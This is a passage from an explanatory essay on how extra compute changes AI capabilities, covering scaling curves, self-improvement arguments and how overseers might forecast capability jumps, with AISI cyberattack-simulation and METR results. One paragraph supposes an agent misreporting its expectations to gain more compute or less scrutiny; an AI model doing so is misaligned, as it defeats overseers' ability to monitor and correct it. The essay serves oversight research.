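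A model might also be able to estimate the value of further reasoning but fail to act on its estimates during a long exam. *TRIAGE* (2026) separates these abilities by having models commit to which problems they will try, and how much of the budget each will get, before they start.

Training and better organisation both seem to help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict roughly how much reasoning a problem would need and whether it was worth attempting, and the models' scores rose under tight budgets. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly decided what work was worth doing next kept improving with larger budgets where ordinary agents often levelled off. It did better in every comparison at the main budget settings, across four test sets and three leading models. These results measure the quality of the agents' decisions, so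 they are only indirect evidence of how well the agents forecast.

### Predicting training experiments

An agent might use more computing power for training, like the chess program that plays practice games before a tournament. It would then need to predict the result of an experiment. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models two programs for the same machine-learning task and a report on the data, and asked which program would perform better. Over 18,438 comparisons, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and choosing the more complex program gave 50.8%.

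Even this modest ability let an agent discard unpromising programs before running them, and it reached its results six times as fast as an agent that ran everything. But the models were much worse at ranking longer lists. They identified the best program only 31% of the time, and their rankings had a correlation of only 0.23 with the real order. An agent with many possible uses for new computing power would have to rank a long list too.

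A record of earlier experiments can improve the predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *BAGEN*, trained a model to propose changes to how small language models are trained. Testing every proposal would have taken more than a million processor-hours, so they used a second language model to read the results of past experiments and predict how much each proposal would help.

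The trained model's proposals improved results more on average than those of GPT-6 Sol, a stronger general model. On one of the two types of model they tried to improve, 39% of the trained model's proposals still made the result worse, compared with 52% of GPT-6 Sol's. When GPT-6 Sol could read 300 past results, only 30% of its proposals made the result worse.

The second model's predictions became unreliable when nobody updated its records. Training favoured the proposals it rated highly, including those it overrated, and its rankings eventually became worse than random. Minhua Lin and colleagues prevented most of this decline by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the records. An agent comparing many ways to use a larger machine would face the same danger, because the highest forecast is also the most likely to be too high.

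### Are statistical predictors better than the agent's own report?

Overseers can fit a statistical predictor to an agent's past runs instead of relying on what the agent says about itself. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents a method that predicts, before each task, an upper limit on the number of steps the agent will need to succeed. With a target of 90%, the limits should be high enough for nine tasks out of ten.

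The method builds on a rule for adjusting the limits. The rule moves a setting nine units towards caution after a limit proves too low, and one unit back after a limit holds. These adjustments balance when one limit in ten is too low.

People often stop an agent before it succeeds, so they can't tell whether the limit would have held. Lotan and colleagues therefore continue a random sample of the stopped runs and give the failures they find extra weight. If they continue one run in four, each failure counts as four. They proved a bound on how far the limits' average success rate can fall below the target. In tests on software engineering, information retrieval and instruction following, their limits were lower than those of another calibrated method and had a success rate closer to the target. The bound applies to the average over many tasks, so the limit for a particular task may still be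 badly wrong.

Predictors of this kind could also estimate the value of a larger budget. The gain from doubling a 20-step budget is the agent's chance of succeeding within 40 steps minus its chance of succeeding within 20. If the agent has solved 50% of similar tasks within 20 steps and 65% within 40, the doubling should add about 15 percentage points. The data must include runs that continued past 20 steps and still failed, because leaving them out would make the extra steps look more useful than they are.

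Other predictors estimate which questions should get more computation. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small programs to estimate how much reasoning each question needed from either the question's text or the language model's internal activity. On school-level arithmetic problems, using these estimates to divide a fixed budget raised accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points over an equal division, more than half the gain possible with perfect foresight. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained a similar predictor of a model's average accuracy on each question and used it to calculate the gain from further attempts. Allocating attempts this way also consistently beat equal division.

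On familiar tasks, a predictor fitted to past runs is probably a better guide than an agent's unaided report. Such predictors divided a budget better than an equal split, while the models in the 20-question exams divided it worse. This comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and problems. *BAGEN* made a more direct comparison in the simulated warehouse, between agents' predictions and a simple formula that assumed the agent would keep using resources at its average rate so far. The agents predicted their use of storage space better than the formula did, especially early on, but the formula was often about as good at predicting costs.

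An agent's report can therefore contain information that its past compute use doesn't, and overseers could use it as one input to a statistical predictor. The predictor could learn, for example, that Sol's time forecasts are usually three times too high, or that a particular agent is usually right when it declares a task impossible.

Statistical predictors are weakest when the task or the budget is new. On a new kind of task, the estimates from *BAGEN*'s trained models scored only 17–36% as high as on the original task. A predictor fitted to runs of up to 40 steps also has to extrapolate to estimate what 4,000 steps would achieve.

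## Do the curves found in games carry over to language models?

Language models, like chess programs, can use more computing power in training or while they work on an answer. But a board game has exact rules, a short list of legal moves, an undisputed result and a limit to how well anyone can play. Most of the work people give language models lacks at least one of these, which changes how much extra computation helps and how well anyone can predict the gain.

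### What a board game provides

A chess program applies exact rules, so it can compute without error the position that any sequence of moves leads to. A language model that reasons about a software bug without running the code has to work out what each line would do, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is free of mistakes only 37% of the time. Language models make mistakes like these in chess too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that leading reasoning models in a 2025 exhibition often blundered or chose illegal moves.

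Game programs can search systematically because they choose from a short list of moves. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so it can't examine every continuation even a few tokens ahead, and further thinking helps only if the model already tends to propose good ideas. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives this as one reason developers long preferred to spend computing power on training. Early models wrote such poor answers that improving the model helped more than generating more answers.

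A game has an undisputed result, from which a program can learn which of its ideas worked. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with good tests provide feedback that is almost as clear, but a business plan doesn't. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used a chess engine to grade the moves of a language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it to outperform a much larger general model, gpt-oss-120b, on several chess tests. Some measurements taken before the final stage of training, such as how often the model made things up, predicted how well it would play afterwards. Few other subjects have a grader that is so accurate and easy to run. Even in chess, the engine graded only the moves, and some of the trained models gave reasoning that didn't match the move they chose.

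Someone forecasting chess strength knows that the curve must flatten near perfect play, and roughly at what level. Test scores for language models also have a maximum, but it is a limit of the test rather than of the model's ability. A model that scores 99% on school arithmetic can't improve much on that test, however much better it becomes at mathematics.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

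A language model can use run-time compute to reason for longer before it answers or to make many separate attempts. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that neither normally leaves a lasting change in the model. The benefit therefore doesn't carry over to the next problem, as with search in chess.

Separate attempts at a problem are easier to analyse. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But when researchers averaged over many problems, they found that the failure rate fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that very hard problems can explain the difference.

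Let f(p) describe how common each value of p is among the problems. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems where p is tiny, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose that f(p) is close to c·p^(b−1) when p is near zero, where b and c are constants. Writing u for pk then gives

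F(k) ≈ c·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du, for u from 0 upwards

The integral is now a constant, usually written Γ(b), so the average failure rate is about c·Γ(b)·k^(−b), a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for the negative logarithm of average success, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this kind of tail of hard problems.

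The table compares one problem with two sets of problems. In the first set, p is equally likely to take any value, so b is 1. The second set has more nearly impossible problems, and b is ½.

| Attempts | Failure on one problem with p = 10% | Average failure, b = 1 | Average failure, b = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 9% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 3% |

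Making ten times as many attempts eventually divides the average failure rate by ten in the first set, but only by about three in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small language models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, while the average across problems followed a power law.

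This explanation also improves forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of p, the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, and calculated the rest of the curve from it instead of extending a line through the average results. If a model has never solved a problem in 1,000 attempts, p could be anything below about 0.1%, so their method only requires the fitted distribution to put the right share of problems in that range. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of that from extending the line. Extending the line took 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

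On real problems, the failure rate could stop falling before it reaches zero. If a model has no chance of solving 5% of them, its average failure rate will level off at 5%, and a limited sample can't distinguish those problems from ones it would solve once in a million attempts.

### Why attempts need a checker

The power law counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. To benefit from extra attempts, an agent also has to recognise the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. After ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right. But if the model submits its most common answer, it becomes more likely to submit the wrong one as it makes more attempts.

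An imperfect checker has a related limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer it accepts. On a problem with p = 10%, the submitted answer is right 92% of the time. When p = 0.1%, accepted wrong answers outnumber right ones by about ten to one, so the agent is right only 9% of the time, however many attempts it makes. The hard problems that determine the power law therefore need the most reliable checker. A chess program's evaluation is also imperfect, but its search can correct the errors whenever the search reaches the end of a game.

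Training can also reduce what repeated attempts achieve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems and makes successful approaches more likely. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems than the original when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given 1,024.

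Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time before training. Afterwards, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never, because it no longer uses the approach they need. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 20% to 48%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in a thousand attempts falls from practically 100% to 80%. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this kind of narrowing. In matched samples of answers to the same question, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

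Training does not always make further attempts less useful. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In Hex, extra training could reliably replace some of the search. A language-model agent would have to measure whether its training had made further attempts more or less useful.

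### When longer reasoning helps, stops helping or does harm

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models by accuracy and average computation per question. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computation and then levelled off. On two easier mathematics tests it levelled off below 10^16 operations per question, but on competition mathematics and graduate-level science it kept rising well beyond that. Each point on these curves is a different model, so an agent couldn't use them to predict its own gain from thinking longer.

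In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had agents predict events from January to March 2026 while news articles arrived day by day. They varied the reasoning effort of one model, GPT 5.5, which was the most accurate they tested. Its predictions improved as effort rose, with a large gain at the second-highest of its five settings but no further gain at the highest.

This plateau was well below the best possible score. At the highest setting, the agent answered 24.8% of the 330 questions correctly. It got 31.2% right when it considered each question separately, one day before the answer became known, and 17.9% when no new articles arrived during the simulation. A chess program always sees the whole board, but a forecasting agent may lack news that more reasoning can't supply.

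A simple model shows how a plateau can turn into a decline. Suppose a model is right on a share A of questions, and further reasoning corrects a fraction a of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction s of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − A)·a − A·s

If a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers (a) and spoils 5% of its right ones (s), it gains 7.5 percentage points when it starts at 50% accuracy. It gains nothing when it starts at 80%, and loses 2.5 points when it starts at 90%, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose.

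In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning reduces accuracy. In one, they told models about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when asked to reason at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

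Gema and colleagues also tested models without setting how long they should reason, and compared the shortest and longest of five answers to each question. When the questions contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. Its accuracy didn't fall like this when they asked for longer reasoning. An answer can be long because the model has already become confused, so comparing the shortest and longest answers doesn't show that length caused the mistakes.

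Later work found declines on ordinary tests too. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models did between 41% and 74% of their thinking after their accuracy had peaked, and they finished 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the highest point on a noisy curve is usually above the last one even if accuracy hasn't really declined. But changing an answer late did more harm than changing it early, and *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also found that models tended to abandon correct answers when they reasoned for longer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates this harmful overthinking from the kind that only wastes computation. Stopping early saves computation in both cases but improves accuracy only in the first.

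Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy can also depend on how developers trained the model. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning made one audio model's accuracy collapse, and accuracy was erratic after standard reinforcement learning. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. When the training also penalised overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. An agent that measured its curve before such training would therefore learn little about its curve afterwards.

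### How predictable are the gains from training?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors to study how reinforcement learning improves language models. They fitted each model's success rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets the steepness, which Khatri and colleagues measured at about 2 for their best method. With B = 2, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times C_mid and 98% by eight times.

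They fitted the curve to the earlier part of each run, then continued training to test it. Cheng and colleagues later ran a similar test that also measured skills outside the training data.

| Test | Compute used for the fit | Compute at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, smaller model | 50,000 processor-hours | 100,000 | Close match |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | 16,000 processor-hours | 45,000 | Close match |
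| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics | 200 training steps | 350 steps, nearly twice the compute | Reliable |
| Cheng and colleagues, coding and planning | 200 training steps | 350 steps, nearly twice the compute | Much less reliable |

These are short extrapolations compared with the hundredfold ones in StarPilot and Craftax. They are also easier near the ceiling. Between four and eight times C_mid, the example curve rises by only about 4% of the total gain, so a forecast of no change would look quite accurate. Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times and found that the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way, on a scale from 0 to 1. This variation between runs is not a measure of forecast error.

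Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on 1,000 mathematics problems set aside from the collection they used for training. This resembles forecasting a Hex program's rating on the board it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues' weaker results in coding and planning suggest that the curve for an agent trained on one kind of work may not hold for another kind.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, which has no ceiling. Within the range used for fitting, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued, the model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear forecast more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit is therefore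 weak evidence that either formula will be accurate far beyond that range. Similarly, Houdini's measured gains agreed with several very different estimates of perfect play.

The ceiling also depends on the method, not only on the model. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings. A developer who chose a method from short trials could therefore pick one that others would outperform with more computation. Fitting the curves makes that mistake less likely, but doesn't show how well an untried method would perform.

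### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", tasks on which small language models score close to chance and larger ones suddenly do well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right independently, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a perfect answer is then the accuracy on each digit raised to the tenth power, so steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden jump in the score.

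| Accuracy on each digit | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting each digit, but the share of fully correct answers barely rises until accuracy on each digit reaches about 80%. A smooth curve might have predicted the improvement if the score had been the share of correct digits.

Other explanations attribute the change to the model itself. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe one theory in which models acquire knowledge in separate units, and another in which harder skills depend on simpler ones. In the second, a model can show no progress on a task until it has learned enough of the simpler skills, and then improve sharply. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, making large gains in some short periods of training and then reaching plateaus. In 2025 Ellis-Mohr and colleagues still described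 the origin of sudden abilities as debated. The two explanations are compatible, since strict scoring could cause some jumps and missing skills could cause others.

The all-or-nothing result still matters, whichever score is chosen. If a program needs ten correct changes to work, a user who gets eight still has a broken program. Forecasting depends on whether some finer measurement gives warning of a change in that result.

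One common method first predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, and then uses an S-curve to convert the loss into a test score. This works well if some existing models have begun to improve on the test. If they all still score at chance, many S-curves will fit, and the method can't predict when scores will start to rise, just as it is impossible to predict this from the rating of a Hex program that still plays at random. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite cases in which test scores stopped rising, or fell, while the loss kept improving.

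Giving a model many attempts at each problem can measure its ability more finely. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on an ordinary test, but a larger sample can show its success rate rising from one in 1,000 to one in 100. This method requires a reliable way to check answers, and it cannot be used to anticipate a jump in performance if the model's chance of success is zero until shortly before the jump.

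### What do chess curves imply about self-improving AI?

Chess ratings are also part of a broader argument about AI systems that help design their successors. Yudkowsky thinks the crucial unknown is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k more. If k is 0.5, one unit grows to a total of two (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), and progress stops. If k is above 1, progress keeps accelerating.

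Delays also affect the speed of growth. In Fermi's nuclear pile, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the reaction had not depended on those late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Similarly, an AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would improve more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software or obtain existing computers.

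In a Princeton CITP post, Edward Felten took the straight line in chess ratings as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If designing machines works the same way as chess, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine whose intelligence rose from 10 to 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast, and its intelligence would grow with time T like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this pattern "very plausible" for machine design, but accepted that nobody can be sure.

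Some evidence suggests that the curves carry over to language models. In Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), ten times as much training compute removes only about 30% of the loss that training can remove. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year, while hardware and algorithms improve for both. In their calculations, the richer developer's lead in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. But they are unsure whether this applies to reinforcement learning or to models that learn from their own data, since such models can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain.

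Felten's argument also depends on measuring chess skill by rating rather than by strength. If a machine's measured skill determines how fast it improves itself, the two measures give very different forecasts. In the table, I is the machine's effective computing power, and the second and fourth rows use exponents from board-game training.

| Rate of self-improvement proportional to | Growth of I over time T |
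|---|---|
| log I, as with an Elo rating | about T log T |
| I^0.55, as with strength in Connect Four | about T^2.2 |
| I, as in the toy model of random numbers | exponential |
| I^1.25, as with strength in Hex | faster than exponential |

The last case would reach infinity in a finite time, so it could hold only for a while. The chess record doesn't show which row applies to machine design. Chess programs also approach perfect play, which shrinks their gains, while machine design may be much further from its limit.

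Yudkowsky's main example of high returns is human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also points out that humans could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, while an AI system could do the equivalent.

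The evidence from games supports part of this case. AlphaGo's new method added far more strength than its extra hardware did, and KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the training computation of comparable programs. But people made both discoveries, and neither program made the next one, so these examples don't show that the gains would compound. The language model trained to propose better training methods is a more direct example of reinvestment. It improved the small models it worked on, though many of its proposals made results worse.

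**The case for gradual progress.** Yudkowsky attributes a third view to the economist Robin Hanson, though without Hanson's confirmation. On this view, each AI system would contribute only a small part of total progress, because billions of people and many other machines would be working on the same problems. AI would speed up growth gradually, though not necessarily slowly. Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year.

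Paul Christiano, who suggested the toy model, also expects mostly continuous progress. He reasons that before anyone builds a system that is extremely good at research, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that will already have sped up research. The chess record, which has no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, fits this expectation. Go and poker fit it less well, since AlphaGo and the first workable search methods for poker brought sudden gains.

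A defender of gradual progress could reply that far fewer people worked on Go and poker than now work on language models, so large improvements were more likely to go unnoticed. This would make jumps rarer among the best language models in the field, but an individual agent could still jump if it adopted a method that others already used, or obtained far more computing power in a single step than it had ever had.

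## Can overseers see a capability jump coming from the compute an AI obtains?

An agent's overseers may learn that it has obtained more computing power before they see any change in what it can do. That gives them some warning only if they can estimate what the extra compute will change.

### What the overseer and the agent each know

An overseer at the company that runs an agent can usually see how much computing power the agent used and how well it scored. The overseer can also start hundreds of copies of the agent from the same state, give them different computing budgets, and compare them with other models that have already had a larger budget. An agent working on a task normally sees only its own run, so the overseer can better forecast average results on familiar kinds of work.

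The agent may know more than the overseer about a particular task. Suppose it is trying to open a locked file and has tried 200 of 4,000 possible passwords. It knows that twenty times as many attempts will finish the list, while the overseer's records show only another failure. The agent may also have just written a tool that makes each attempt faster, which no past score reflects. But agents are often overconfident, and one that wants more computing power or less scrutiny could misreport what it expects.

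Overseers outside the company have less information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. A regulator who reads the published version can't repeat the analysis. A chip count alone is even less informative, because well-run training jobs typically use only 35% to 50% of a chip's peak speed.

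### A procedure for forecasting the gain

An overseer who can run tests could forecast the effect of a larger budget as follows:

1. Run the agent on the same set of tasks at several budgets, each at least twice the last.
2. Set aside the results from the largest budget.
3. Fit at least two curves of different shapes to the other results.
4. Use each curve to predict the results set aside, and discard any curve that misses by more than the margin of error.
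5. Refit the remaining curves to all the results. Report the range of their forecasts and the largest budget at which to trust them.

In the invented example below, an agent attempts 500 tasks at each compute budget. The overseer fits two curves to the first three results. With each doubling of compute, the steady curve adds 2.3 percentage points to the success rate, and the accelerating curve multiplies it by 1.47.

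| Tokens per task | Measured success | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 2 million | 6.0% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| 4 million | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| 8 million (set aside) | 11.8% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| 80 million | not measured | 18% | 45% |

Both curves pass the test because the measured 11.8% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. When the overseer refits them to all four results, the curves predict 14% and 17% at 16 million tokens, but 20% and 40% at 80 million.

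The test checked a forecast only one doubling ahead, so the overseer has no evidence that either curve holds much further than that. In an honest report, the overseer would forecast 14% to 17% at 16 million tokens, plus sampling error, and say that they don't trust the fit beyond that budget. They could also mention that one plausible curve reaches 40% at 80 million tokens, which may be a good reason to run a larger test. At 32 million tokens the curves predict 17% and 25%, which are far enough apart for another 500 tasks to favour one of them.

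The procedure fails if every score is zero, as would happen with a Hex program that still plays at random. The overseer then needs a finer measure, such as the number of steps an agent completes before it fails.

### What larger budgets revealed in safety tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how test budgets affect the abilities it measures in AI models. In many of its cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the total grows quickly with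 many tasks and repeats.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers and colleagues, looks for plateaus in these tests and five others. It counts a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By that definition, all ten models tested on the flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

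The table gives the average gains in the other five tests when the researchers went beyond the largest budgets that evaluators typically use. Some budgets rose much more than others, so the table also gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget to make the rows easier to compare.

| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the top budget |
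|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One or two of six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

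Performance on TerminalBench improved very little with a larger budget, but the budget grew by only a factor of 1.4. The estimated gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, though both estimates are rough. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. HealthBench is a clearer case of a plateau, since more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

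A small token budget can hide a dangerous ability. In AISI's simulation The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, but the average number of steps completed would have given some warning. At that budget, it rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

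Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, completed 22 steps on average, and was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its score on The Last Ones levelled off within 100 million tokens, high but below the maximum. Both versions had the same budget, so an overseer who watched only run-time compute would have missed the improvement.

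These simulations have no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off security alerts. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

### How the budget changes the apparent rate of progress

AISI also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon for 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI found that the tokens a task needs grow in proportion to its human time or somewhat more slowly, so if the budget had been the only limit, twenty times as many tokens should have raised the horizon at least twentyfold. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so something besides the budget was limiting the models.

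The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the estimate probably depends on extending a curve past the length of the longest task.

Newer models gained more from the larger budget. Over a year of model releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An overseer who forecast next year's models from small-budget tests would therefore underestimate both the starting level and the rate of progress.

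Such a trend can quickly become outdated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at the smaller budget, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

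AISI is now developing ways to predict high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but it still lists this as an open question.

### METR's measurements at the frontier

METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons for 50% reliability were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but did less well when success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecast based on coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent with more compute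 would choose a research direction.

An earlier METR forecast looked too low within weeks. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. November's figure of 27 hours is within Cotra's range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

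The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

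An apparent jump may also come from the scale used to measure capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent's horizon rose tenfold after it received more compute, an overseer would need to know where the horizon started before calling this a jump.

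Critics doubt that test horizons describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates that extend METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. An overseer who relies on METR's curve might therefore overestimate AI's ability to do autonomous research. This gap is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which more closely resemble the checkable tasks on which models do best.

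### Can training errors give an earlier warning?

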